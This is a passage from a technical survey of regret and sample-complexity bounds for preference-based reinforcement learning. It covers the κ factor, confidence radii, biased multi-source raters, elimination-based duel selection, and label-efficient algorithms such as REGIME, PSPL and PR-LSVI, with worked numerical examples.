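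Pacchiano and colleagues' confidence radius is proportional to κ, and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' to √κ. The latter explain that replacing V with a matrix that weights each duel by the slope removes √κ from the radius, but that it reappears in the regret bound. They keep V because updating it after each duel takes little computation.

A bound with a smaller power of κ can still be larger. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Pacchiano and colleagues' regret bound grows as κd√T when the environment's dynamics are known, while Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' grows as √(κd³T), where d is the number of features. The first is smaller whenever κ is less than d. With 80 features, it is about a quarter of the second when κ = 5.1 but larger than the second when κ = 150.

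A linear link has the same slope everywhere, so κ disappears. *Human-in-the-loop* (2022) proves a bound for linear preference functions, and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues point out that it avoids κ for this reason. But a probability can't go above 1, so a line that covers differences of up to 10 can have a slope of at most 0.05. A difference of 0.2 then gives the better trajectory only 51% of the votes, and the learner needs about 10,000 duels to detect it instead of 400. In simulations by Novoseller and colleagues, the slope that kept all probabilities valid produced noisier preferences than any of their logistic judges. A wide range of returns therefore still makes learning harder because it forces a smaller slope, but the difficulty grows in proportion to the range, not exponentially as it does with κ.

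The definition of κ also varies between papers, which matters when comparing bounds. Pacchiano and colleagues take the maximum over the feature vectors of single trajectories, while Schlaginhaufen and colleagues take it over differences between them, which can be twice as long. With vectors no longer than 1, that changes κ from 5.1 to 9.5. Mao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL*, have 1/κ in their regret bound, so a small κ means a hard problem. Li and Yan instead use κ for how far a language model's initial behaviour departs from what people prefer.

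### One bit for a whole trajectory

The answer to each comparison depends on the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2020) gives this dependence as a main reason the problem is harder than a bandit problem.

After the first duel, the ridge regression estimate is a multiple of the feature difference. It gives positive weight to state-action pairs that the winner visited more often, negative weight to those that the loser visited more often, and zero weight to those they visited equally often. Most of these weights will be wrong, since the winner probably did several irrelevant things along with whatever the judge liked. Later duels correct the mistakes only if the irrelevant behaviour sometimes appears without the behaviour the judge liked.

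Suppose that whenever a gait covers 2 metres more than its rival, it also stumbles once more. With the operator's true weights of 0.1 per metre and −0.5 per stumble, the longer walk is worth 0.3 less and wins 43% of the time. Weights of −0.15 per metre and 0 per stumble give the same 43%, so more comparisons of this kind can't distinguish the two sets of weights. They lead to opposite behaviour, though, because the true weights reward distance, while a learner that adopted the second set would look for a gait that covers no distance. The ellipse is long and thin, and runs diagonally across the two features. To shorten it, the learner needs to compare gaits that differ in distance but stumble equally often, or that cover the same distance but differ in stumbles.

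With 20 states, 4 actions and trajectories of fixed length, the learner has 79 independent directions to learn and needs at least 79 duels to cover them all. Other methods of assigning credit make stronger assumptions about which states resemble each other. Besides the linear regression, Novoseller and colleagues tried two methods based on Gaussian processes, which assume that similar inputs have similar rewards. The choice of method made little difference to performance in their three simulated environments, though the Gaussian process methods often did best. Novoseller and colleagues don't have a complete regret proof for the Gaussian process methods.

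### Not knowing where actions lead

The confidence set covers only the reward. A learner that does not know how the environment responds to actions is also unsure which trajectories a policy will produce. It therefore cannot compute the policy's expected features exactly, and could choose a bad policy even if it knew every reward weight.

This second kind of uncertainty is easier to reduce, because the learner sees every state it passes through. Novoseller and colleagues count which states follow each state and action, and turn the counts into a probability distribution over possible environments. A duel between two 20-step trajectories gives 40 observed transitions and one bit about the reward, so they expect the learner to work out the environment much faster than the rewards. Even a duel between a policy and itself, which may reveal nothing about the reward, adds to the counts.

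Pacchiano and colleagues add an allowance for uncertainty at each step of a trajectory. It is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times the learner has taken that action in that state. A policy that passes through rarely visited states gets a large total allowance, so it stays under consideration even if its estimated return is poor. In their regret bound, κ multiplies only the part from learning the reward, while the numbers of states and actions appear only in the part from learning the environment.

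### A radius that is too small or too large

Suppose the learner discards a policy once its estimated return falls short of another's by more than the margin ρ√(xᵀV⁻¹x). If the true weights w* lie in the confidence set, the best policy always survives this test. Let x be a rival's expected features minus those of the best policy. The true difference w*·x is then at most zero, so

ŵ·x = w*·x + (ŵ − w*)·x ≤ ρ√(xᵀV⁻¹x).

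The rival can look better only because of estimation error, which the margin covers. If the true weights lie outside the set, this argument fails, and the learner may permanently discard the best policy.

We can calculate the effect of the radius for policies A and B, whose returns differ by 0.2. We assume that the feature difference is always 1, the learner uses the line with a slope of one quarter, and λ is negligible. After n duels, the margin is ρ/√n and the standard error of the estimate is about 2/√n.

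| Radius ρ | Chance of discarding A at a check after 10 duels | Typical number of duels before discarding B | Regret from those duels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| 6 | 0.03% | 900 | 90 |
| 20 | 0 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

A radius of 2 leads to under-exploration. The 10% figure is for a single check. A learner that checks after every duel is more likely to discard A, since it would do so if A lost the first two duels, which happens 20% of the time. Pacchiano and colleagues and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues therefore choose a radius for which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights stay inside the set in every round. A radius of 20 leads to over-exploration, because B stays in play for an entire 10,000-round run, long after the evidence against it is overwhelming. The number of duels before B is discarded grows with the square of the radius, so doubling the radius for safety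 quadruples the regret from keeping B.

Radii derived from proofs tend to be larger than necessary. With two features, vectors no longer than 1 and δ = 5%, the radius in Pacchiano and colleagues' elimination rule is about 200 at T = 10,000. A learner using it would need well over a million duels to discard B.

### Raters who depart from the ideal judge

These radii all assume that the answers come from one consistent judge whose only errors are random. In practice, labels may come from several people, other models or simple rules, and each source may have its own bias. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies how these biases affect regret.

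In each round of the model, the learner runs its chosen policy and a fixed reference policy, and M sources each say which trajectory is better. A source's probability of preferring the learner's trajectory may differ from an ideal judge's, but for every source these differences add up to at most ω over the T rounds. For example, a source that is off by 0.1 in 500 rounds and correct in all the others has a total difference of 50. The sources may be wrong in different rounds and directions, and their errors may depend on what has happened so far. Regret here is a form of preference regret, the loss in the probability that the ideal judge prefers the learner's policy to the reference.

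Ignoring logarithms and other factors, their algorithm has regret at most √(T/M) + ω, and they prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case than the larger of those two terms. Adding sources reduces the first term because random errors average out. With T = 10,000, going from one source to four reduces it from 100 to 50. If ω is 50, adding more sources after that helps little, because the bias is already as large as the noise. When the learner must also learn how the environment works, the bound has another term that M does not reduce, because all the sources label the same two trajectories and so extra sources give the learner no additional transitions.

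The proof that ω is unavoidable uses a simple example with two actions. The ideal judge would prefer the better action to the reference 60% of the time and the worse one 50% of the time, but the sources answer at random, with equal probability, whatever the learner does. Each source is therefore off by 0.1 whenever the learner picks the better action, which adds up to at most 1,000 over 10,000 rounds. The answers don't depend on which action is better, so averaged over the two possibilities, the learner picks the wrong one half the time and loses 500.

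Shi and colleagues also prove that treating all the feedback as ideal can be much worse than this. They consider a learner that weights all labels equally, sets its confidence radius to cover only random noise, and acts on the most favourable reward in its confidence set. For some problems, its regret is at least on the order of ω√T, capped at T. With T = 10,000 and ω = 10, that is 1,000, while the rate for their own algorithm is about 110 even with a single source. The bias shifts the regression estimate, and because the radius is too small, the true preferences fall outside the confidence set. The learner then acts on a wrong estimate for many rounds. Adding sources does not prevent this, because averaging removes the noise but not the bias.

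Their algorithm gives less weight to duels on which the reward models still in its confidence set disagree most, because a biased answer there could shift the estimate furthest. It also widens the set's radius to allow for ω, which the user has to supply. If the true ω is larger than the value supplied, the guarantee may fail. In the simplest case, √(T/M) is a reasonable default, since it gives the same rate as perfect sources would.

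These results are reassuring only for small budgets. An ω of 10 over 10,000 rounds is an average error of a tenth of a percentage point. A rater who is consistently off by five percentage points requires an ω of 500 over the same 10,000 rounds and 50,000 over a million, so ω grows in proportion to T. No algorithm can then guarantee sublinear regret for every such rater, although a consistent bias does no harm if the best policy still ranks first.

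## Choosing pairs by elimination and optimism

The learner can use its confidence set to choose the next duel. It identifies the policies that might still be the best, then runs the two of them whose difference in return it is least certain about. Pacchiano and colleagues use this rule in LPbRL (Logistic Preference-based Reinforcement Learning), the algorithm their regret bounds apply to.

### How LPbRL picks a duel

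Suppose for now that the learner knows how the environment responds to actions, so that it can compute the expected features φ(π) of every policy. For two policies π and π′, let x be the difference φ(π) − φ(π′), and let

u(π, π′) = √(xᵀV⁻¹x)

be the uncertainty of the pair. A round of LPbRL then goes like this:

1. The learner estimates the weights ŵ from all the votes so far.
2. It keeps every policy π for which ŵ·(φ(π) − φ(π′)) + ρ u(π, π′) ≥ 0 against every rival π′.
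3. From the policies it has kept, it picks the pair with the largest u.
4. It runs both policies, gets a vote and adds the new feature difference to V.

The left-hand side in step 2 is the largest difference in return that any weights in the confidence set allow. The learner is optimistic about each policy in that it drops one only if another policy is better under all weights in the set.

Step 2 limits over-exploration, because the learner stops running a policy once the votes show that another is better. Step 3 prevents under-exploration. A policy paired with itself has an uncertainty of zero, so the learner can't pair its favourite with itself while a policy with different expected features remains a candidate. The learner retests every policy each round, so an eliminated policy can return if later votes change the estimate.

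### One round, worked through

Suppose there are three policies and two features. The design matrix has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the learner's estimate of the first weight is much more precise than its estimate of the second. It estimates the weights as 0.5 and 0.4, and its radius is 0.5. Policy P1 has expected features (1, 0), P2 has (0, 1) and P3 has (0, −1), which gives estimated returns of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.4.

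| Pair | Estimated difference in return | Uncertainty | Margin (radius × uncertainty) | Estimated average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 and P2 | 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.255 | 0.05 |
| P1 and P3 | 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.255 | 0.45 |
| P2 and P3 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For P1 and P2, the feature difference is (1, −1), so the uncertainty is √(1/100 + 1/4) = 0.51. P2 trails P1 by 0.1, which is less than the margin, so it remains a candidate. P3 trails P1 by 0.9 and is eliminated. The learner therefore compares P1 with P2, at an estimated average regret of 0.05. Choosing by uncertainty alone would lead it to compare P2 with P3, at an estimated average regret of 0.5.

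P2 may still be the best policy, because the confidence set also contains weights of 0.5 and 0.6, under which P2 is the best by 0.1. No weights in the set make P3 the best.

If the estimate and the radius stayed the same, LPbRL would need 22 duels between P1 and P2 before it could drop P2, for a total regret of about 1.1. Eight duels between P2 and P3 would also be enough to drop P2, because their features lie further apart, but they would add a regret of 4. Elimination is better if bad runs are harmful, while the eight duels are better if the only concern is how many answers the judge has to give.

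The result also depends on the radius. With a radius below about 0.2, P2 would drop out immediately and the learner would run P1 against itself, losing 0.1 a round if P2 is the best. With a radius above about 1.8, P3 would survive, and LPbRL itself would pick P2 against P3.

The algorithm's own radius, about 200 for two features and 10,000 rounds, is far above that. With that radius and these estimates, a learner would need at least about 49,000 duels to drop P3. Over the whole run it would eliminate nothing and behave just like the learner that uses uncertainty alone. An engineer who wanted the algorithm to eliminate anything here would have to shrink the radius by hand and give up the guarantee.

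In the paper's notation, this radius is 2κβ + α, where β reflects the noise in the votes. The radius includes α because LPbRL measures uncertainty by the expected differences between policies, while the judge votes on the trajectories that actually occurred. In this example, α makes up about two-thirds of the radius. The paper's proof that the best policy survives uses 4κβ + α, which would raise the radius from 200 to about 266 but wouldn't change how fast the regret grows.

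### Why the regret is sublinear

As long as the true weights stay in the confidence set, the margin covers the estimation error, so the best policy passes the test in every round. This limits the regret a single duel can add.

Let uₜ be the uncertainty of the pair of policies that the learner runs in round t. Take either policy in that pair, and let u be the uncertainty of the pair it would form with the best policy. This policy passed the test, as did the best one, so its estimated return is at most ρu below the best policy's. The estimated difference may be wrong by another ρu, so the true difference is at most 2ρu. The learner could have paired this policy with the best one but chose the most uncertain pair available, so u is at most uₜ. The regret in round t is therefore at most 2ρuₜ.

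It remains to show that the uncertainties shrink. In the worked round, the determinant of the design matrix is 100 × 4 = 400, and one duel between P1 and P2 raises it to 504. The ratio is 1.26, which is 1 + uₜ², and the same formula holds for every duel. Since the features have limited length, the determinant after T rounds can't exceed a fixed power of T, so large uncertainties can't keep occurring. Pacchiano and colleagues use a standard result of this kind,

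Σ uₜ² ≤ 2d log(1 + TB/d),

where B is the greatest length of a trajectory's feature vector. For a given sum of squares, the plain sum is largest when all the terms are equal, which gives

R(T) ≤ 2ρ Σ uₜ ≤ 2ρ √(2dT log(1 + TB/d)).

With two features and B = 1, the average uncertainty is at most 0.058 over 10,000 rounds and 0.007 over a million.

The argument depends on both parts of the rule. If the learner ran P1 against itself, uₜ would be zero, but the loss could still be 0.1 per round. If it kept running P2 against P3, the loss would stay near 0.5 however small the uncertainty became.

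### What the theorems guarantee

For known dynamics, the theorem gives

R(T) ≤ (4κβ + 2α) √(2dT log(1 + TB/(κd))).

Both β and α grow roughly as √d, so the bound grows as κd√T if we ignore logarithms and the limits on the lengths of the vectors. (A remark in the paper gives √κ instead of κ, but the theorem's formula gives the full κ because β is always greater than 1.) The numbers of states and actions do not appear in the bound. The episode length H does not appear either, but it can affect the bound through B. If the features of one step have length at most 1, those of a 20-step trajectory can have length 20, so B can grow with H, and κ grows exponentially with B.

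When the learner does not know the dynamics, it adds its allowance for rarely visited states to the choice of pair as well as to the survival test. It may then run a policy mainly to find out where it leads. For n states and m actions, the regret is at most of the order

κd√T + H²√(nmdT) + H^(3/2) n√(mdT),

again without logarithms. With 20 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, 80 features and κ = 5.1, learning the reward contributes about 400√T and learning the environment about 64,000√T. Novoseller and colleagues expected the environment to be the easier part. The bound does not refute them, because an upper bound can lie far above the regret that actually occurs.

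The bounds in the paper's abstract differ from those in its theorems. For unknown dynamics, the abstract gives (√d + H² + n)√(dT) + √(nmTH), which comes to about 3,900√T with the same figures, or 6% of the theorem's bound. For known dynamics, it gives SHd log(T/δ)√T, without κ. S is probably the limit on the length of the weight vector, since the appendix uses that letter for it. The version that Pacchiano and colleagues published at the AISTATS conference in 2023 has the same abstract and theorems. The theorems are safer to cite because their bounds follow from the proofs.

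### Preferences without a linear reward

LPbRL needs a list of features and a return that is linear in them. *Human-in-the-loop* drops both requirements. Its algorithm, PbOP (Preference-based Optimistic Planning), learns a function that takes two trajectories and outputs the probability that the judge prefers the first. The judge's preferences need not come from a hidden return, but the true function has to belong to a known class, and some policy has to win at least half of its duels against every other policy.

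The learner fits the function by least squares, then keeps every function in the class whose predictions for past duels are close to those of the fit. The uncertainty about a new pair of trajectories is the largest difference between the predictions of any two kept functions. If the predictions range from 0.5 to 0.7, the uncertainty is 0.2. PbOP then proceeds much as LPbRL does. It drops policies that lose to another policy even after a generous allowance for uncertainty. From the remaining policies, it runs the pair with the largest expected uncertainty, including uncertainty about the environment.

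The regret now depends on the *Eluder dimension*, which measures how often the learner can be surprised. It is the length of the longest sequence of pairs in which, for each pair, some two functions nearly agree on all the earlier pairs but disagree on that one. For linear functions of d features it is about d, up to a logarithmic factor. For the logistic curve, the paper's upper bound is larger by a factor of about r², where r is the ratio of the steepest slope to the flattest. This ratio equals κ/4, so the bound depends on κ again when the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model.

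PbOP's target policy may also differ from LPbRL's, because PbOP averages the winning probability over the trajectories that two policies produce. In the earlier example, where policy Q had a higher expected return than P but lost most of their duels, Q would be better by LPbRL's criterion and P by PbOP's. The two criteria agree if the probability of winning rises linearly with the difference in returns.

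The paper also covers rounds with more than two trajectories, for cases where running the robot takes longer than comparing the results. If the learner runs four policies in one round and the judge compares every pair, the judge gives six answers, instead of the two that two separate pairs would give. All four policies then count toward the regret.

### How low the regret could go

No algorithm can keep its regret below the order of d√T on every problem. *Human-in-the-loop* derives this limit from a problem in which the judge gives each trajectory a yes or no instead of comparing two. Any learner built for duels can solve that problem too, by running two policies, counting the one with a yes as the winner, and tossing a coin if both get the same answer. If the first policy gets a yes 70% of the time and the second 50%, the first wins (0.7 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 60% of these duels.

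A learner with very low regret in duels would therefore also have very low regret with yes-or-no answers, which the paper proves is impossible. If the preferences have d unknown weights and the environment's dynamics have p, then for every algorithm there is some problem on which its regret is at least of order (p + d)√T. The table compares this lower bound with the upper bounds, including one by Mao and colleagues for linear MDPs, where transitions and rewards are linear in d known features of the state and action.

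| Bound | Order of regret, without logarithms | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower, *Human-in-the-loop* | (p + d)√T | Linear preferences |
| Upper, *Human-in-the-loop* | (p√H + d)√T | Linear preferences |
| Upper, Pacchiano and colleagues | κd√T | Logistic preferences, known dynamics |
| Upper, Mao and colleagues | dH√T · max(H^(3/2), 1/κ′) | Linear MDP |

*Human-in-the-loop* measures regret in preference probability and sums the losses of both policies, so only growth rates can be compared across rows. In growth rate, its upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of √H in the dynamics term and match in the preference term.

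Pacchiano and colleagues call their rate nearly optimal because linear bandits have a lower bound of the same order, d√T. For two features and 10,000 rounds, d√T is 200, a thousandth of the figure calculated earlier for their bound. The difference comes from constants, logarithms and κ, so the regret in any particular run remains quite uncertain even though the rates match.

### Are comparisons harder to learn from than scores?

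Mao and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is "not fundamentally more inefficient" than learning from numerical rewards. Their algorithm, RTPQ (Recursive Trajectory-based Preference Q-Learning), is a form of Q-learning, which estimates the return still to come after each action. They measure a problem's difficulty by its *Dual Episodic Eluder Dimension*, which is meant to capture both things that make trajectory comparisons hard to learn from, the length of the trajectories and the fact that the answers are only relative. In a linear MDP this dimension is of order dH, which leads to the bound in the table. Their general result also recovers the best known bounds for dueling bandits and for learning from a score at the end of each trajectory.

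The conclusion is right about the dependence on T, since regret grows as √T with both scores and comparisons. The upper and lower bounds both grow linearly with the number of features.

The factors in H and κ′ can be large. For 20-step episodes, H^(3/2) is 89. If κ′ is the smallest slope of the preference curve, then 1/κ′ is the quantity called κ above, and it exceeds 89 once returns can differ by about 4.5. If returns can differ by 10, 1/κ′ is 22,000, and the bound is about 250 times what the horizon term alone would give. Mao and colleagues call the bound near-optimal only up to factors that depend on the horizon and the problem.

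The bound for linear preferences has no κ, partly because it measures regret in preference probability rather than return. With the slope of 0.05 from the earlier example, each unit of this regret corresponds to 20 units of return.

Part of the difficulty is credit assignment, which arises even without comparisons. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that sees a numerical reward only at the end of each trajectory and must work out which actions earned it. For n states and m actions, Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, achieve a regret of order √(nmH³T) from one score per trajectory and show that this is nearly optimal in the long run. The rate still depends on the horizon H but not on κ, because a score, unlike a vote, keeps rising when one trajectory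 is far better than another.

Researchers also disagree about how easily a method that learns from scores can be adapted to learn from comparisons. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* calls the problem "much harder" than ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the efficient algorithms use the *Bellman update*, which computes the value of a state from the reward there and the value of the states that follow. A learner that never sees rewards can't apply it directly. By contrast, *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) connects preferences to existing algorithms for ordinary reinforcement learning and reports no statistical overhead and only a small computational one in many settings.

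The result's guarantees apply only to the final policy, as Schlaginhaufen and colleagues point out. Regret is harder to control. Suppose a learner turns votes into scores by comparing every new trajectory with one from the same baseline policy. The scores may be good, but the learner has to run the baseline in every round. If the baseline's return is 0.2 below the best, it adds 0.1 to the regret each round, so regret grows linearly for as long as the comparisons continue.

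*A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in a broader setting, where rewards can depend on internal states that the learner does not see. It shows that a naive conversion, which treats the algorithm for scores as a black box, always fails. The conversion it proposes instead has to use the algorithm's inner workings.

It is still unclear how much of the gap is real, because the lower bound of (p + d)√T contains neither H nor κ and so doesn't show that regret must depend on them. On the evidence so far, regret grows with T at the same rate for comparisons and scores, but the proven guarantees for comparisons can be far weaker when episodes are long or returns differ widely.

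### Searching over pairs of policies

All of these guarantees are stated in terms of the number of duels and don't cover computation. LPbRL selects the most uncertain pair among all surviving policies, and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note that maximising this kind of uncertainty is computationally intractable even with a finite number of states and actions.

The number of policies alone does not make the problem difficult. With 20 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, there are about 10²⁴¹ ways to assign an action to every state at every step. But if the reward weights are fixed and the features add up over steps, a computer can find the best of these policies with about 32,000 multiplications. It works backwards from the last step, using the Bellman update to find the best action in each state. This works because the reward for a step does not depend on what the policy does at other steps.

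Uncertainty does not split up like that. The square of u(π, π′) contains products of visits to one state and visits to another, so whether an action increases it depends on what the two policies do elsewhere in the episode. The computer could get round this by using the fact that

u(π, π′) = the largest value of θ·(φ(π) − φ(π′)) over all θ with θᵀVθ ≤ 1.

For any one θ the problem is easy again, since the computer only has to find the best policy for the weights θ and the best one for −θ. But it also has to search over θ. It can try a few hundred directions when there are two features, whereas even two values per coordinate would give 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, combinations when there are 80. LPbRL must also restrict the search to policies that pass the survival test.

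The general features that Pacchiano and colleagues allow also mean that the best action may depend on the whole history. With 20 states and 4 actions, there are already 128,000 possible histories at the third step, which makes working backwards impractical even for a single known set of weights. Pacchiano and colleagues write the choice of pair as a maximisation but give no procedure for solving it.

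The usual defence of these algorithms is that they show what can be learned from the votes, even if the computation is impractical. *Human-in-the-loop* describes PbOP as statistically efficient, which is a claim about the number of episodes. If an algorithm achieves low regret, however long it takes to compute, then the votes contain enough information, and any further difficulty lies in using it. A practical method with much higher regret could therefore, in principle, do better without more votes, but this result doesn't provide a practical way to choose the next duel.

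The defence is stronger when the list of policies is short. The 7,840 gait settings of AMBER-3M form about 31 million pairs, and a computer could check all of them between two walks. Elimination is then practical, and the size of the radius matters more than the search.

Most approaches to larger problems avoid searching over pairs. The reduction in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* uses existing algorithms for planning, though its guarantee covers only the final policy. Methods that sample reward weights at random need only the best policy for each sample, which standard solvers can often find. For such a method, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove a bound of √(κd³T), which is larger than d√T by a factor of √(κd). With d = 80 features, the √d part of that factor alone makes the bound about nine times as large.

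## Limiting the number of labels, or seeking only a good final policy

So far the learner has asked for a label after every duel, and every poor run has added to its regret. Many projects have only one of these concerns. In a simulator, only the number of labels matters, while an engineer who tunes a gait in the laboratory, before anyone depends on the robot, may care only about final-policy error. In both cases the learner can run worse policies, though this helps less than one might expect.

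### The price of separate phases

The simplest plan is to explore for K duels, pick the policy that looks best, and run it from then on. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1. The learner explores without regard to regret, so each of the K duels can add a loss of order one. Its estimates of return are then off by about 1/√K, as with any average of K noisy answers, and the policy it picks can fall short of the best by about that much in every remaining round. Ignoring constants,

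regret ≈ K + T/√K.

More exploration raises the first term and lowers the second. Their sum is smallest at K = (T/2)^(2/3), where it is about 1.9 T^(2/3). For a million rounds, K is about 6,300 and the regret is about 19,000. The simpler choice K = T^(2/3) = 10,000 gives 20,000. A learner whose regret grows as √T would have regret of about 1,000.

The second learner does better because it loses less per duel as it learns. If in round t it runs only policies within about 1/√t of the best, its losses over T rounds add up to about 2√T. The two-phase learner still loses as much in its last exploratory duel as in its first, although by then it has enough evidence to rule out the worst policies.

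The earlier learner that compared only A with B lost far less than T^(2/3), but it had already discarded C, and we chose its number of duels to suit a gap of 0.2. The T^(2/3) rate applies when the learner must fix K without knowing the gaps between the policies.

If only the final policy matters, the error after K labels is about 1/√K, so an error of 0.01 takes about 10,000 labels. Ignoring regret does not improve this rate. A learner with √T regret could stop after K duels and pick at random from the policies it has run, and its expected error would also be √K/K = 1/√K. Pure exploration does, however, let the learner choose pairs only for their information and postpone labelling until all the runs are over.

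### One budget for steps and another for labels

*Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* counts environment steps and comparisons separately, because human answers are usually harder to obtain than environment steps. The aim is to find, with high probability, a policy whose return is within ε of the best, where returns lie between 0 and 1.

The paper's first algorithm, Preference-based Policy Search (PPS), needs a simulator that can start from any state. It works backwards from the last step and treats the actions in each state as the arms of a dueling bandit. To compare two actions, it takes each one, then follows the best policy it has found for the later steps, and asks the judge which of the two partial trajectories is better. With n states, m actions and H steps, PPS needs H²nm/ε² labels and H times as many simulator steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.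 For 20 states, 4 actions, 5 steps and ε = 0.1, that is 200,000 labels and a million simulator steps.

A robot without such a simulator has to learn to reach each state itself. The second algorithm, Preference-based Exploration and Policy Search (PEPS), sets an artificial reward of 1 for reaching the target state and 0 otherwise, and uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to learn to get there. These practice runs need no judge. When the robot reaches the state, it tries one action and continues to the end of the episode. On a later visit it tries the other action, and the judge compares the two trajectories.

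PEPS needs no more labels than PPS, up to constants. The leading term in its number of steps is larger by a factor of n/ε, which is 200 in the example, so the extra exploration requires more steps, which are easier to obtain than labels. A variant gives every state the same number of episodes instead of a fixed target accuracy. Based on the leading terms, it would need about 50 times fewer steps in the example but four times as many labels.

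Neither algorithm uses features. They count votes, so they work only if the policy with the higher expected return wins more than half of its duels, by a margin proportional to the difference in return. This condition can fail when returns vary from run to run, as with policies P and Q earlier. The paper proves that under a judge who never makes a mistake, three policies can even form a cycle in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first.

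In simulations on a small grid and on random problems with 20 states, PEPS ended with better policies than Dueling Posterior Sampling. The test favored PEPS because it scored only the final policy, while Novoseller and colleagues designed Dueling Posterior Sampling to keep regret low. The budget was at most eight episodes per state, or about 160 in the 20-state problems, so PEPS can be useful with far fewer episodes than its guarantee requires.

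### Running every trajectory before asking anyone

The judge's answers do not enter the design matrix, so a learner can plan all its duels before the judge has seen any of them. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, build an algorithm called REGIME on this fact. It has four stages:

1. The learner explores the environment without labels until it can predict where each policy leads.
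2. It picks N pairs of policies one after another, each time taking the pair with the largest uncertainty √(xᵀV⁻¹x) given the pairs already on the list. Then it runs them all.
3. The judge labels the N pairs of trajectories, in any order.
4. The learner fits the reward weights by maximum likelihood and computes the best policy for them.

LPbRL uses the same measure of uncertainty, but it first eliminates policies that the votes have shown to be worse. REGIME has no votes to use, so it does nothing to avoid terrible policies until the end of stage 2. But the judge does not have to wait while the robot walks. A laboratory could also record one set of gaits and show it to several operators with different tastes, as long as the same features describe what they all care about.

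Leaving out the horizon, the limits on vector lengths and logarithms, REGIME needs

- κ²d²/ε² labels, and
- (n²md + κ²d²)/ε² pairs of trajectories.

With 20 states, 4 actions, 80 features, κ = 5.1 and ε = 0.1, REGIME would need about 17 million labels, while Zhan and colleagues calculate that LPbRL would need about 29 million. The saving is much larger when a few features describe a large environment. With 1,000 states and 10 features, REGIME would need about 260,000 labels and LPbRL, by the same calculation, about 4 billion. In the first environment, REGIME saves almost no labels when κ is 150, because learning the reward then accounts for nearly all of the total.

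The factor κ² is a serious weakness for a method that collects its preference labels last. REGIME chooses all its trajectory pairs before it receives any labels, so it cannot stop making comparisons whose outcome is nearly certain, as an adaptive learner can.

Zhan and colleagues also propose a version in which the judge compares two actions in the same state, assuming that the best policy takes over afterwards. In this version, κ depends on how much return a single wrong action can lose. If whole trajectories can differ by 10 in return but one wrong action never loses more than 1, κ falls from 22,000 to 5.1, and the number of labels depends on the square of κ. However, the judge now has to know what the best policy would do next, and comparisons of whole trajectories were attractive because they avoid this requirement.

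### Starting from old labels

Many projects have a dataset of comparisons before the learner starts running. In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) study how to add new comparisons to such a dataset when only the final policy matters. Their algorithm, PSPL (Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning), uses two parameters to account for a rater of limited competence. λ describes how close the rater's estimate of the reward weights is to the true weights, and β describes how consistently the rater's answers follow that estimate. At β = 0, the rater chooses at random.

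PSPL uses the old comparisons to form its initial beliefs about the reward and the environment. In each new round, it draws two reward-environment pairs from those beliefs and computes the best policy for each pair. It then runs both policies and updates its beliefs using the rater's answer. After the last round, it returns the best policy for the most probable reward and environment.

The online phase in Agnihotri and colleagues' method has no rule that makes the two policies differ, so comparing them becomes less informative as the learner's beliefs narrow, as in Dueling Posterior Sampling. They nevertheless call this phase pure exploration.

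Their guarantee covers *Bayesian simple regret*, which is final-policy error averaged over the learner's beliefs. After K online rounds it is at most of order

√(p₀ n²mH³ / K),

where p₀ limits the chance that a policy built from the old comparisons alone is far from the best. If N is the number of old comparisons and γ limits the rater's error rate, then

p₀ = 2 exp(−N(1 + γ)²) + exp(−N(1 − γ)³/4).

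With 20 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, 1,000 online rounds and no help from the old labels (p₀ = 1), the full formula gives 411. Returns can't exceed 20 in this setting, so a value of 411 guarantees nothing. With N = 100 and γ = 0.2, the formula gives 0.7.

Such a large improvement from 100 labels is suspicious, because the formula contains no term for how well the file covers states and actions, although Agnihotri and colleagues write that poor coverage weakens the bound. The formula would give 0.7 even if the rater had compared the same two trajectories 100 times, and we could learn nothing from those answers about actions that neither trajectory contains. The bound is credible only for files that cover what the best policy does.

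Exact beliefs are hard to compute, so the practical version of PSPL approximates the random draws. For each draw, it keeps each online label with probability 75% and each old label with probability 60%, adds noise to the prior, and finds the most probable reward and environment given the altered data. Agnihotri and colleagues tested it on Mountain Car and on RiverSwim, a chain of states in which the agent must swim against a current to reach the large reward. Error fell as the number of old labels grew and as the rater became more competent, and PSPL did better than LPbRL and Dueling Posterior Sampling.

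In that comparison, PSPL and Dueling Posterior Sampling both used 1,000 old labels to initialise their models. LPbRL got none, because its paper gives no way to include them. The gap between PSPL and LPbRL therefore partly reflects the 1,000 extra labels. PSPL also requires λ and β to be known or estimated.

### Asking only when the answer is uncertain

A learner can also keep its regret low and save labels by running a duel in every round but asking for a label only in some of them. Wu and Sun (2024), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, prove how far this can go. Their main algorithm, PR-LSVI (Preference-based and Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration), works in linear MDPs. A round goes like this:

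1. The learner fits the reward weights to the labels so far and adds random noise, with more noise in directions that the labelled duels have covered poorly.
2. Working backwards from the last step, it estimates by regression how much return follows each action, and adds noise to those estimates as well. If it has hardly any data on an action, it assumes the highest possible return for the remaining steps.
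3. It takes the action with the highest noisy value in each state. This gives the new policy, which it runs against the new policy of the previous round.
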